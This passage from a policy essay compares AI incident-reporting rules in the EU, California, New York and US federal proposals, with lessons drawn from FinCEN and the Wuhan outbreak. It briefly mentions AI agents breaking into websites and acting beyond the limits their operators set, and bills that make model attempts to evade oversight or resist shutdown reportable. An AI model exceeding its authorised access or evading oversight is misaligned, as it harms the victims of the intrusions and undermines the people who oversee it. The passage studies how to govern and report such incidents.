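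The Act does not specify how many days that is. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that sets deadlines, which run from when a company becomes aware that its model was involved. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the Act.

| What the incident involved | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
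| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights and cyberattacks | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A company that signs the code must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. This lets the company give notice early and correct the details later.

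The cybersecurity category comes closest to covering the agent break-ins of 2026. But the Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. It also applies to models placed on the European market. A developer whose unreleased test agent had entered a website without doing much damage could argue that it had nothing to report.

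The Commission has much stronger powers than either American state office. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models. But the Commission can choose whether to use these powers when a report arrives, and Article 55 gives it no deadline for deciding.

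Article 73 of the Act does set a deadline for the recipient. It covers high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or policing. Once its rules apply, a company must report serious incidents to the national authority that supervises such systems, and the authority must take "appropriate measures" within seven days of being notified. The authority could decide that no measure is appropriate, but it would have to read the report first. Neither SB 53 nor Article 55 has a similar requirement for reports about the frontier models whose agents caused the incidents of 2026.

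### A federal obligation without a federal law

No federal law or regulation requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the US government. Lizzi C. Lee, a researcher at the Asia Society Policy Institute, and Simon Hedlin, an AI policy researcher, made this point in a commentary in Delo, a Slovenian newspaper, and noted that bills on the subject had stalled in Congress. Cybersecurity laws generally require the victim of an attack to report it, so a company whose AI agent carried out the attack may have no duty to do so.

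Donald Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who took over the government's personnel office in 2025. Geller (2026) pointed out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American computer networks, was absent from the project.

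The Force dealt with its first case within a week. On 9 October, the day after Anthropic reported the visa applications, the Force told Axios in a statement that disclosing such incidents and repairing the damage was a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), the statement named no penalty or means of enforcement.

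The leaders hardened their tone the following week, warning companies that late notice and inadequate repairs "will not be tolerated". On 15 October they held their first official meeting and adopted a charter. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the meeting began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, but it gave Michael the job of building a system through which developers would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability".

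Two days after the meeting, Clayton gave the visa case as an example of why the Force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk. This seems to conflict with the 9 October statement, which said reporting was already mandatory. Most likely, the October obligation was a political demand, and Clayton was describing a legal requirement the Force might later recommend.

A political demand can still have an effect. Ferguson's commission can act against companies over unsafe products, and it took steps towards doing so in the days after the companies signed their accord with Trump in late September. Clayton said that the Force had immediately told Anthropic to help the organisations affected, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. The Force, with the president's backing, thus acted quickly without a statute. But no rule made it respond, and the next administration could abolish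 it or ignore the reports it receives.

In October the Force told companies to report immediately, but on 12 November Michael was still only describing progress on national reporting standards. Until he finishes his system, an American developer could in good faith send a warning to the wrong inbox, as OpenAI did in Australia.

Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, was hopeful about this sequence and suggested that what followed the visa applications might matter more than the applications themselves. He argued that incident reports would make AI harms easier to deal with by giving everyone the same factual record to work from. That is a good argument for common reporting standards, though officials would still have to decide what to do with the record.

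### The voluntary practices of 16 October

The day after the Force's first meeting, CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance on incidents that happen while companies train and test AI agents. NIST is a Commerce Department agency that houses CAISSI, the government's AI testing centre. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices.

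Its definition of an incident is far broader than California's. An "SI control incident" happens when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator has set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The definition excludes actions that result from an attacker's instructions, but it covers unauthorised payments and messages to outsiders as well as hacking. The Medicare breach, the visa forms and probably the police tip would all qualify. The agencies also define a "near-miss" as an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Near-misses are the information an early-warning system needs most.

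The last three practices in the guidance cover reporting. Developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including organisations that were not its final target, and give the technical staff of those affected timelines and transcripts. They should first make any reports the law requires to CISA and law enforcement, then share what they know about incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA. They should inform the public when and where the law requires it. The outline in The National Law Review gives no deadlines in hours or days for any of these steps.

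NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from May, defines reporting as a formal notice to a government body designated to receive it, and information sharing as a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments. By these definitions, developers share information with CAISSI and the NSA. Neither agency has to assess the information or reply.

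CAISI might also lack the means to check a developer's account of a serious incident, even if it had a duty to do so. Lee and Hedlin put its annual budget at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. Yet American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, and British developers released one.

Voluntary guidance can become harder to ignore over time. According to the National Law Review, these practices are likely to become the benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and the new definitions are likely to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. A company that ignored the advice to notify a victim might then have to explain itself to a court or an insurer. But that pressure would come after the harm and apply only to the developer, so the agencies would still be free to ignore a warning.

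NIST plans to update its main document on responding to computer incidents and may add a section on AI systems that malfunction or act in unintended ways, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. It will also study what AI incident reports need to contain. More than 400 people took part in the workshop behind these plans, and some warned that agent failures could unfold faster than people can react, which would make even a reporting deadline of a few hours too slow to stop an incident in progress.

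### Liability relief and the December dates

By November the Force was offering companies protection as well as threatening them. It met on 12 November and discussed how to persuade companies to report incidents. Published accounts differ over which companies would benefit. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, reported that the Force advised agencies to limit legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, and perhaps longer, so that AI companies would report serious ones. Bloomberg's source was an unnamed official.

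Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* instead describes advice that regulators hold back from punishing companies whose defences were overwhelmed by AI-driven attacks. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* says the Force wanted operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Both accounts describe relief for victims, and one draws on an official statement, so this version is better supported.

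The two kinds of relief would produce different warnings. Relief for victims would encourage a hospital or bank to report an attack, but it would do little to reveal an intrusion that the victim had not noticed, such as the one at the Medicare portal. Relief for developers could reveal those intrusions, because only the developer has the agent's logs, but it would also weaken the developer's reason to prevent them. Either kind would rest on advice to agencies. A separate 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about digital threats was due to expire in December.

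The Justice Department has set up its own task force to coordinate investigations and lawsuits involving AI. The task force is the department's main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force. Its founding memorandum, dated 13 October, says prosecutors should notify the task force on request when they want to open an AI case. According to the National Law Review, this extra step might slow investigations. Companies do not have to send the task force incident reports.

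On 3 December members of the Force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed the White House accord on AI in September. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci*, the accord commits companies to internal controls, dedicated internal teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee the work. Trump has called the accord "morally binding". Lee and Hedlin noted that it contains nothing about notifying regulators and sets no deadline for reporting an incident.

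The December meeting set dates for the commitments, according to a White House statement that CNA reported. The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for controls that would stop models entering digital systems in unexpected ways. They also agreed that by 31 January 2027 they would have minimum internal standards in place and would "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review their compliance.

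These steps could help developers discover incidents sooner, but none of the dates is a deadline for telling the government or a victim. The companies will also choose and pay the accord's overseers.

### The US–China channel

Trump and Xi Jinping, China's leader, agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for their governments to tell each other about AI incidents. Lee and Hedlin called it the most concrete result of the two leaders' meeting. They thought its main weakness was that neither government can pass on information its own companies have not provided.

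The United States lacks a law to make companies provide it. China's government has far more power over its technology companies, but Lee and Hedlin write that oversight of AI there is split among the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry, the science ministry, the main economic planning agency and others, with no central body for AI safety. Some of these agencies lack technical expertise, while many of the best-qualified specialists work at private institutes that have no authority to inspect a company's models or logs. A report of an incident could therefore reach an official who had the power to act but could not judge how serious the incident was.

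Lee and Hedlin recommend that China's Cyberspace Administration set reporting rules while technical bodies develop and check the tests. In the United States, they want binding rules on testing, independent auditors with reporting duties, and an effective response mechanism run by the Force. Both countries could make these domestic reforms without waiting for a treaty. The two governments expected to hold the next round of their AI dialogue in November.

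### A test agent enters a foreign government's website

The rules are easiest to compare through an example. Suppose a Californian developer finds on 2 March 2027 that, two weeks earlier, one of its test agents used a flaw in a foreign government's statistics website to copy unpublished figures. The agent injured nobody and did not damage the site. The developer also operates in New York and Europe, and has signed the EU code and the White House accord. It is subject to the rules as they stood in early December 2026, plus New York's law.

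| Recipient | Must the developer tell it? | By when | What must the recipient then do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign agency that runs the website | Not under the American rules above; NIST, NSA and CISA recommend it | No date | Whatever its own country's law requires |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Probably not, as nobody was hurt | 17 March, if the law applied | Review the report and count it in a yearly summary |
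| New York's new AI office | Probably not, for the same reason | 5 March, if the law applied | Nothing by a set date |
| EU AI Office | Perhaps, if the website belongs to an EU country | 7 March under the code | Nothing by a set date, though it may investigate |
| Super Intelligence Force | Yes, according to its October statement | "Immediately" | Nothing specified |
| CISA | Only if a cybersecurity law applies | Depends on that law | Depends on that law |
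| CAISSI and NSA | No | No date | Nothing |

A cautious developer would tell the foreign agency, the Force and perhaps the AI Office on the first day. A less cautious one could wait and then inform the Force in general terms without breaking any of the state laws. None of the American rules would entitle the foreign agency to the information, even though the agency needs it most because it has to repair the website. If the website belonged to the Chinese government, the US government could use the new channel to warn it, but only if the developer had told the US government first.

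The rules would require much more if the agent had also disabled an ambulance dispatch system and a patient had died as a result. The developer would then probably have to report to California within 15 days and to New York within 72 hours. If patients were still in danger, California's 24-hour rule would also apply. The EU code would call for a first report within ten days because of the death, or within two days if the incident had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. Yet these laws still set deadlines mostly for the developer. California's office could take months to review the report without breaking SB 53.

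### California's proposed changes

In November 2026 a panel appointed by Newsom proposed closing some of these gaps by cutting the reporting period for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and expanding the reporting of safety incidents to government agencies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel's members were Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office under Joe Biden; Rob Reich of Stanford University; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; and Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive.

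A shorter deadline could have brought earlier notice of the Medicare breach. Counted from 12 August, when OpenAI had documented the access, a 48-hour rule would have required notice by 14 August and a 15-day rule by 27 August, instead of 10 September. This assumes that the rule covered the breach and required notice to Australia. SB 53 as it stands would probably have done neither. It is unclear whether the proposed expansion would change that, because the panel's report dealt only with catastrophic risk.

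The panel also recommended that state officials be able to order the emergency shutdown of an AI system when a company refuses to contain it, and that developers of large systems be required to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. At present, the recipient of reports can review a warning but cannot order anyone to act on it. A shutdown power would be most useful during an incident, but during the Hugging Face attack officials would not have known whom to order to stop, because OpenAI had not yet recognised the agents as its own. The power therefore depends on better detection, which two of the panel's other proposals could improve. Under these proposals, the state would license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, so that auditors would depend less on the goodwill of the developers they check, and would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

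Newsom, whom many expect to run for president, presented the plan as a response to federal inaction. He leaves office before legislators can pass most of it. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly with them to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. In the same week as the report, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents.

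## One recipient for every report

If a developer's test agent strays into a foreign government's website in 2027, the developer will have to consider reporting to seven American and European offices, as well as the website's owner. The offices do not share a definition of an incident. The simplest proposed remedy is for every developer to report to one body, whose staff would log each report, judge its urgency and pass it to an agency that could act.

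With a single recipient, developers would know where to send reports. Reports from rival companies would arrive in the same format, so staff could notice if three companies had seen the same failure in a month. The office would also hold a complete list of reports, which no office does now. But it would only receive, assess and refer them. Other agencies would still decide what to do, and a report could reach the right agency without anyone acting on it.

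### Two plans from one think tank

In June 2024, the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy group, published two plans of this kind, a day apart, that put the recipient in different offices.

*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) proposed an office in the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls. Developers of the most advanced models would have to send it the results of their tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The office would sort the reports and pass them to working groups, one for each kind of danger, each led by an agency with the right expertise. The Energy Department, for example, would lead the group on nuclear weapons. Each group would check whether the capability was real and prepare a response.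 If hundreds or thousands of lives were at stake, the matter would go to the president and the National Security Council.

This plan comes closer to early warning than any reporting law now in force, because a test result can arrive before anyone misuses the model. It is also cheap. Kraprayoon and colleagues estimated that 15 staff with $8 million a year could handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, most of them from five to ten companies.

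The bureau was already receiving some reports under an executive order that Joe Biden had signed in 2023. Kraprayoon and colleagues warned that the next administration might overturn the order's reporting requirements, and Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. As a fallback, they proposed voluntary agreements between companies and the government. If no government office could receive the reports, they suggested an independent clearinghouse, protected from antitrust lawsuits when it passed safety information between competitors.

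The other plan covered incidents and left reporting voluntary. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), in *Message Incoming*, proposed a national hub, probably at NIST, that would take reports from companies, researchers, employees and the public. They estimated the cost at $10 million to $25 million a year. They favored NIST because it does not punish companies, and compared it to NASA, which runs a confidential reporting system for pilots and air traffic controllers on behalf of the aviation regulator. Contributors could stay anonymous to everyone except the hub's staff, and would get earlier or fuller access to other people's reports in return.

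Hub staff could follow up on credible reports and share them with other agencies, but they would not have to. A company embarrassed by something its own model did would also have little reason to report it, as the late disclosures of 2026 suggest.

### The bills in Congress

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican in the U.S. House of Representatives, proposed mandatory reporting in the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). The Commerce Department would have 180 days to decide which models and developers the law covered. Covered developers would have to report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that a reportable incident had happened. Reports could be incomplete, with details to follow.

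The long list of reportable events includes theft of model weights and attempts by a model to evade oversight, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems. Some capabilities would be reportable even if nobody had used them, including serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and an unprompted ability to speed up AI research. Near-misses would count if only luck or an outsider had prevented serious harm. Developers would not have to report incidents that their own safeguards had stopped. This exemption keeps the number of reports down, but it hides how often every safeguard except the last had failed.

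California's law probably did not cover the Medicare breach, but Moran's bill probably would have, because it would require a report of unauthorised access even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI had documented the access by 12 August, so its report would have been due by 19 August, 22 days before it wrote to Australia. But the report would have gone to the US Secretary of Commerce, and the bill does not require anyone to tell a foreign victim.

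The Secretary's own firm deadlines are for notifying Congress. He would have 48 hours to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about a report that presented an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and 30 days to tell them about any other report. Moran's press release, which the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* reproduced, put evidence of a self-improving model in the 48-hour group, but the bill's text does so only if the danger is imminent or ongoing. Congress would at least learn that a warning existed, which is more than California's yearly summary provides. Commerce could demand records and fine a developer up to $2 million a day for breaking the reporting rules, but the bill gives it no new power to make a company fix the model.

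Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, included a reporting clause in a much broader discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Developers would have 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the director of CAISSI, which the draft calls by its older name, CAISI. The director would have to review every report from a developer, but the draft sets no deadline for the review. It defines incidents to include loss of control of a model and failure of its safeguards, even if no one is harmed.

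The most urgent cases would take another route. Under the draft, a developer that discovered an imminent risk of death or serious injury would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* instead describes this as a report to CAISSI. The draft makes the 24-hour rule an exception to the 15-day one, so on a literal reading the most serious reports might go to a local police force and never reach the office meant to receive them. The summary probably reflects the sponsors' intent, and they could correct the draft with one sentence.

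In July, Obernolte introduced a successor in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security. It cut the reporting deadline to 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. An incident could qualify under three of the bill's four categories without causing actual harm.

S. 5601, a bill by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would cover only Pentagon suppliers. It would apply to any company that holds or seeks at least $100 million in Defense Department AI contracts, if the company or the maker of the model it uses has spent at least $1 billion on AI research in three years. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), a supplier would have 72 hours to report anything that poses an acute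 national security risk, and the defence secretary would have seven days to inform the armed services committees.

That bill is mainly about spies, thieves and saboteurs who tamper with models, so an agent that broke into a stranger's website might not be covered. Its reach would also depend on which companies were selling to the Pentagon. In May, during a dispute over military use of Claude, the Pentagon left Anthropic out of the agreements it announced. Still, purchasing rules don't require a general AI law, and a supplier that wants the contract has a strong reason to comply. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) described the proposal as a mix of new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance.

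### More addresses

Most of these bills would lengthen the list of recipients.

| Proposal | Recipient | Deadline for developers | Replaces an existing recipient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moran's bill | Secretary of Commerce | 7 days | No |
| Great American AI Act draft | CAISSI, with copies to state attorneys general who ask | 15 days | Probably, the state offices |
| S. 5601 | Secretary of Defense | 72 hours for acute risks | No |
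| H.R. 9333 | NIST, through a voluntary programme | None | No |
| House draft of the yearly defence bill | Pentagon programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities | Not settled | No |

The last two rows come from House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* and a House Armed Services Committee print. H.R. 9333 would also create a national database of AI flaws. In *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), the law firm Wiley called the Pentagon programme the first of its kind but found its details vague. A similar measure from 2024 went into a House package of more than 20 bills in April 2026, according to *Ross Bill Included in Bipartisan Proposal to Advance American Leadership in AI*, from Congresswoman Deborah Ross's office.

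Only the Great American AI Act would merge much of the reporting. It would bar states from regulating model development and carry the main reporting duties of the California and New York laws into federal law. Even so, any state attorney general could ask to receive the reports and could sue. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) defends this by arguing that the federal government then "isn't a single point of failure". The defence is reasonable, because reports filed through one channel can still have several readers, and a state could act on a report that Washington ignored.

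The merger might be temporary, though, because the ban on state laws and the section of the draft that establishes CAISSI would both expire three years after enactment. Unless Congress renewed both, developers might have to report to the state offices again, and the federal office might lose its legal basis.

Congressional committees help explain why the proposals name different recipients. Committees have proposed sending reports to the agencies they oversee: the Science Committee's bill sends them to NIST, and the armed services committees' proposals send them to the Pentagon. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Semafor report that some incoming Democratic committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when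 the current Congress ends in January, so sponsors will have to start again, and the new majority could choose a single recipient before it sets a deadline.

### Sorting a thousand reports

Suppose Congress chose one office to receive every report, and it received 1,000 a year, the top of the range that Kraprayoon and colleagues expected. Suppose also that five of them described a grave danger, and that the staff flagged 90% of the grave reports and wrongly flagged only 5% of the others.

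- Grave reports flagged: 0.90 × 5 = 4.5
- Other reports flagged: 0.05 × 995 = 49.75
- Share of flagged reports that are grave: 4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 49.75) ≈ 8%

The agencies downstream would receive about 54 flagged reports a year, roughly one a week, and eleven out of twelve would be false alarms. Grave reports are so rare that even a small error rate on the other 995 produces far more false alarms than correct flags. The accuracy figures are assumptions, since nobody has measured how well anyone sorts AI reports, and small changes to them would change these results a good deal.

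| Case | Flagged per year | Share of flagged that are grave | Grave reports missed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 54 | 8% | 0.5 |
| Staff wrongly flag 1% instead of 5% | 14 | 31% | 0.5 |
| 10,000 reports, still five grave | 504 | 0.9% | 0.5 |
| A second check of every flagged report, equally accurate | 7 | 62% | 0.95 |

An 8% hit rate may be good enough. In the earlier example, a $200 million response that would prevent a tenth of a $50 billion loss was worth its cost if more than 4% of warnings were right. With 10,000 reports the rate falls below 1%, and the same response would waste money. Too many trivial reports can therefore do damage even if they are all true.

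A second check removes most of the false alarms but raises the number of grave reports missed from one every two years to almost one a year. The calculation also assumes that the two readers make mistakes independently, but a report that a company has worded blandly would probably mislead both. An office that sorts reports needs a way to reopen the ones it set aside, especially when a similar one arrives from another company.

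The FAS budget looks adequate for this work, since fifteen people handling 1,000 reports a year would each have about 67. American finance has had a single recipient with a much heavier load.

### Mortgage-fraud reports before 2008

Since April 1996, American banks have had to file suspicious activity reports (SARs) on suspected crimes with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury Department. A bank normally has 30 days to file after it detects the facts behind a report. FinCEN keeps the reports in a database that the FBI, other investigators and banking regulators can search. FinCEN's statistical series *The SAR Activity Review – By the Numbers* gives the yearly totals.

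| Year | Reports of mortgage fraud | All reports from banks and similar lenders | Mortgage fraud share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 (from April) | 1,318 | 62,388 | 2.1% |
| 2000 | 3,515 | 162,720 | 2.2% |
| 2001 | 4,696 | 203,538 | 2.3% |
| 2002 | 5,387 | 273,823 | 2.0% |
| 2003 | 9,539 | 288,343 | 3.3% |
| 2004 | 18,391 | 381,671 | 4.8% |
| 2005 | 25,989 | 522,655 | 5.0% |
| 2006 | 37,313 | 567,080 | 6.6% |
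| 2007 | 52,868 | 649,176 | 8.1% |

The warning was the growth in the yearly number of reports, which almost doubled in 2003 and again in 2004. Few of the reports would have alarmed anyone alone, since a typical one described a borrower or broker who had lied on an application. Anyone with access to the database could have seen the growth by early 2005, but a system that looked only for individually serious reports would have missed it.

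FinCEN published its first full analysis of mortgage fraud in November 2006. It found that reports of it had increased twentyfold between 1996 and 2005, a slight overstatement because the 1996 figure covers only nine months. FinCEN thought the true number of frauds was much higher than the number reported. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, mortgage brokers who arranged two-thirds of new loans had no federal oversight, and many lenders that were required to file reports did not.

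The analysis appeared only seven months before two Bear Stearns hedge funds collapsed. The FBI had used the reports to find cases, and the banking regulators could read them, but FinCEN had no power over lending standards and the regulators had no duty to respond to its findings. In February 2012 FinCEN closed the gap in its coverage by requiring mortgage companies and brokers outside the banking system to file reports, more than seven years after Swecker had asked Congress for something similar.

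So a single recipient gathered good evidence of a growing danger, and it made almost no difference to mortgage lending before the crash.

The other lesson is that heavy penalties for failing to report can produce too many reports. In 2004 the authorities penalised two banks, Riggs and AmSouth, heavily for failing to report suspicious activity, and total reports rose 37% the next year. William Fox, then FinCEN's director, complained of "defensive filing", in which banks reported doubtful transactions to protect themselves from penalties. Előd Takáts, an economist then at the International Monetary Fund, argued in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2007) that a bank fined heavily for missing a crime but not for filing a useless report will report almost everything, so investigators can no longer tell from its reports which cases matter.

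Defensive filing cannot explain the rise in mortgage fraud reports, which increased almost fivefold between 2002 and 2005 while reports of all kinds nearly doubled. How much filing is useless is also less clear than banks suggest. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 of them and found that in 2017 a median of 4% of their reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. But investigators often search the database without telling the bank, so the survey must miss some uses.

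Five to ten AI companies could not produce half a million reports, as thousands of banks did, but they could produce far more than 1,000 if every blocked attempt by an agent to open a forbidden file counted. Moran's bill creates the same incentives as FinCEN's reporting system, with daily fines for failing to report and no penalty for reporting too much. But it also requires Commerce to describe the reportable categories clearly and avoid undue burden. The quality of those rules would largely determine what the recipient could learn.

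### Wuhan, December 2019

A single recipient also fails if reports never arrive. The International Health Regulations, the treaty behind WHO's emergency declarations, require each country to keep one office, the national focal point, in constant contact with WHO. The country must notify WHO through that office within 24 hours of assessing a health event that may be an international emergency.

Officials decide whether to notify WHO of an event by asking whether its effect on public health is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it might spread across borders, and whether it might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. Two yes answers are enough. The 24-hour deadline runs from the country's own assessment, so a government that is slow to assess has not yet missed it. The same is true of a developer that is slow to discover an incident. WHO may also ask a country to verify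 unofficial information, and the country then has 24 hours to give an initial reply.

China had built a separate system to keep local officials from delaying reports. During the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, reports of cases had to pass from county to city to province before reaching Beijing, and officials at each level had reasons to hold them back. From 2004, hospitals could enter cases of notifiable diseases online, where the national disease control centre could see them at once. The system included a category for pneumonia of unknown cause, meant to detect outbreaks like SARS.

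Chinese reporting worked much better in 2013, when the government told WHO on 31 March about the first human infections with H7N9, a new bird flu, than it did in Wuhan in 2019. Doctors in Wuhan were seeing unexplained pneumonia by late December, and on 27 December a hospital told the district disease control office. But Steven Lee Myers reported in the New York Times in March 2020 that hospitals held off entering cases in the national system because local health officials wanted to approve them first. National health officials learned of the outbreak on about 30 December, after someone leaked two of the city's internal notices online.

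WHO learned of the outbreak in a similar way. On 31 December its office in China noticed a public statement on the Wuhan health commission's website, while a disease-alert service picked up the leaked notice. WHO asked China for verification on 1 January, and Chinese officials sent information on 44 cases on 3 January. Wuhan then counted few of its cases. Its official total stayed at 41 from 11 to 16 January, while officials applied narrow criteria for a confirmed case and Hubei's provincial leaders held their annual political meetings. China publicly confirmed transmission between people on 20 January.

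The treaty's 24-hour deadline therefore did little good because the information was held up at the local level. China's online system no longer routed reports through local officials, but those officials still had authority over the hospitals. Doctors risked punishment for bypassing them but not for waiting.

WHO got its warning from outsiders and from the city's public notice, which supports letting people other than the responsible party report. Moran's bill takes reports only from developers. The Great American AI Act draft would also set up a confidential channel for the public, though the director would not have to read the reports. It would protect employees who reported violations of federal AI law, with reinstatement and double back pay if the company retaliated. Someone who worked with the agents might then report problems the company had not reported.

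### Protecting those who report

Like Wuhan's hospitals, companies may hold back because whoever writes the report is likely to suffer for it. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed, and when engineers knew, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. He cites work from GovAI, an AI governance think tank, which recommends that regulators collect reports of near-misses and find ways to encourage early and honest reporting.

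Moran's bill would strongly protect developers that file reports. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer or obtain it in a lawsuit, and no federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate or punish the developer. There are three exceptions. Agencies could use the information to prevent or respond to a danger, Commerce could use it to enforce the reporting rules, and the developer would remain liable for anything that others could prove from independent evidence.

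American finance has a precedent here too, but it fits badly. Since 1992, Congress has protected banks from lawsuits over suspicious activity reports, so an angry customer cannot sue the bank that reported him. Those reports are mostly about customers, whereas an AI developer would be reporting its own failure. The aviation system that Croxton and colleagues admire is closer, because pilots report their own mistakes. The regulator generally waives penalties if the violation was accidental and the pilot reported it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

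The exception for independent evidence would have worked well in the Hugging Face case. The platform had its own records of the attack, and a court could still have obtained OpenAI's original logs because the company did not create them for a report. In the Medicare case, the victim did not know anything had happened. If OpenAI had reported only to Commerce, under a law that also exempted the report from public-records requests, Services Australia might never have learned enough to ask for the logs or sue, even though the bill would have preserved its right to do so.

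Sending reports to more than one recipient would also weaken their protection. The bill would not repeal California's law, so a developer with a serious incident might have to send Commerce a protected report and California an unprotected one about the same event. Its lawyers would probably write both as if neither were protected. The Great American AI Act draft has a related problem, because it promises confidentiality but would let state attorneys general receive the reports and sue over breaches of its rules. A separate clause would stop governments from using information a company shares with CAISSI to regulate that company, but it is unclear whether this covers incident reports.

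Protection is easiest to justify for reports that arrive on time and go to the affected party as well as the government. If only those reports were protected, a developer that waited 29 days, as OpenAI did, would lose protection, and a victim would learn of the incident before deciding whether to sue. Moran's bill sets fines for late reports but protects them as fully as prompt ones, and it does not require notice to the victim.

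## A legal duty to respond

FinCEN gathered good evidence of mortgage fraud before 2008, but no banking regulator had to do anything about it. Thomas Woodside made the same point about AI in a 2024 commentary for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), writing that "early warning helps little if there can be no response to it". Congress could put a duty on the recipient of a warning as well as on the sender. The effect of that duty would depend on its wording and on who could enforce it.

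### Four strengths of duty

| Strength | What the recipient must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to ignore | Nothing | CAISSI and the NSA, when developers volunteer information about an incident |
| Duty to consider | Look at the warning, with no set date and no required reply | California's Office of Emergency Services, which must review developers' reports |
| Comply or explain | Follow a recommendation, or give reasons for not following it, by a set date | The US Transportation Department, which has 90 days to answer the national accident investigators |
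| Required action at a trigger | Take a step fixed in advance when a stated condition occurs | Bank supervisors, when a bank's capital falls below a set ratio |

Only "comply or explain" and "required action" count as duties to respond, because only they set a time limit. An agency that only has a duty to consider a warning can read it briefly and do nothing more without breaking the law.

Comply or explain suits warnings that need judgement. In 2005 nobody could have written a rule that Raghuram Rajan's paper on bankers' pay would have triggered automatically, but a law could have required the Federal Reserve to answer it. However, officials who don't want to act can copy the same reasons into every reply. An automatic trigger prevents this because officials settle the response before they know which company it will hurt. But they have to choose the condition in advance, and they may choose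 badly.

### What American courts will enforce

Three Supreme Court decisions largely determine whether anyone could make a federal agency perform a duty to respond. State courts would apply their own law to an office like California's.

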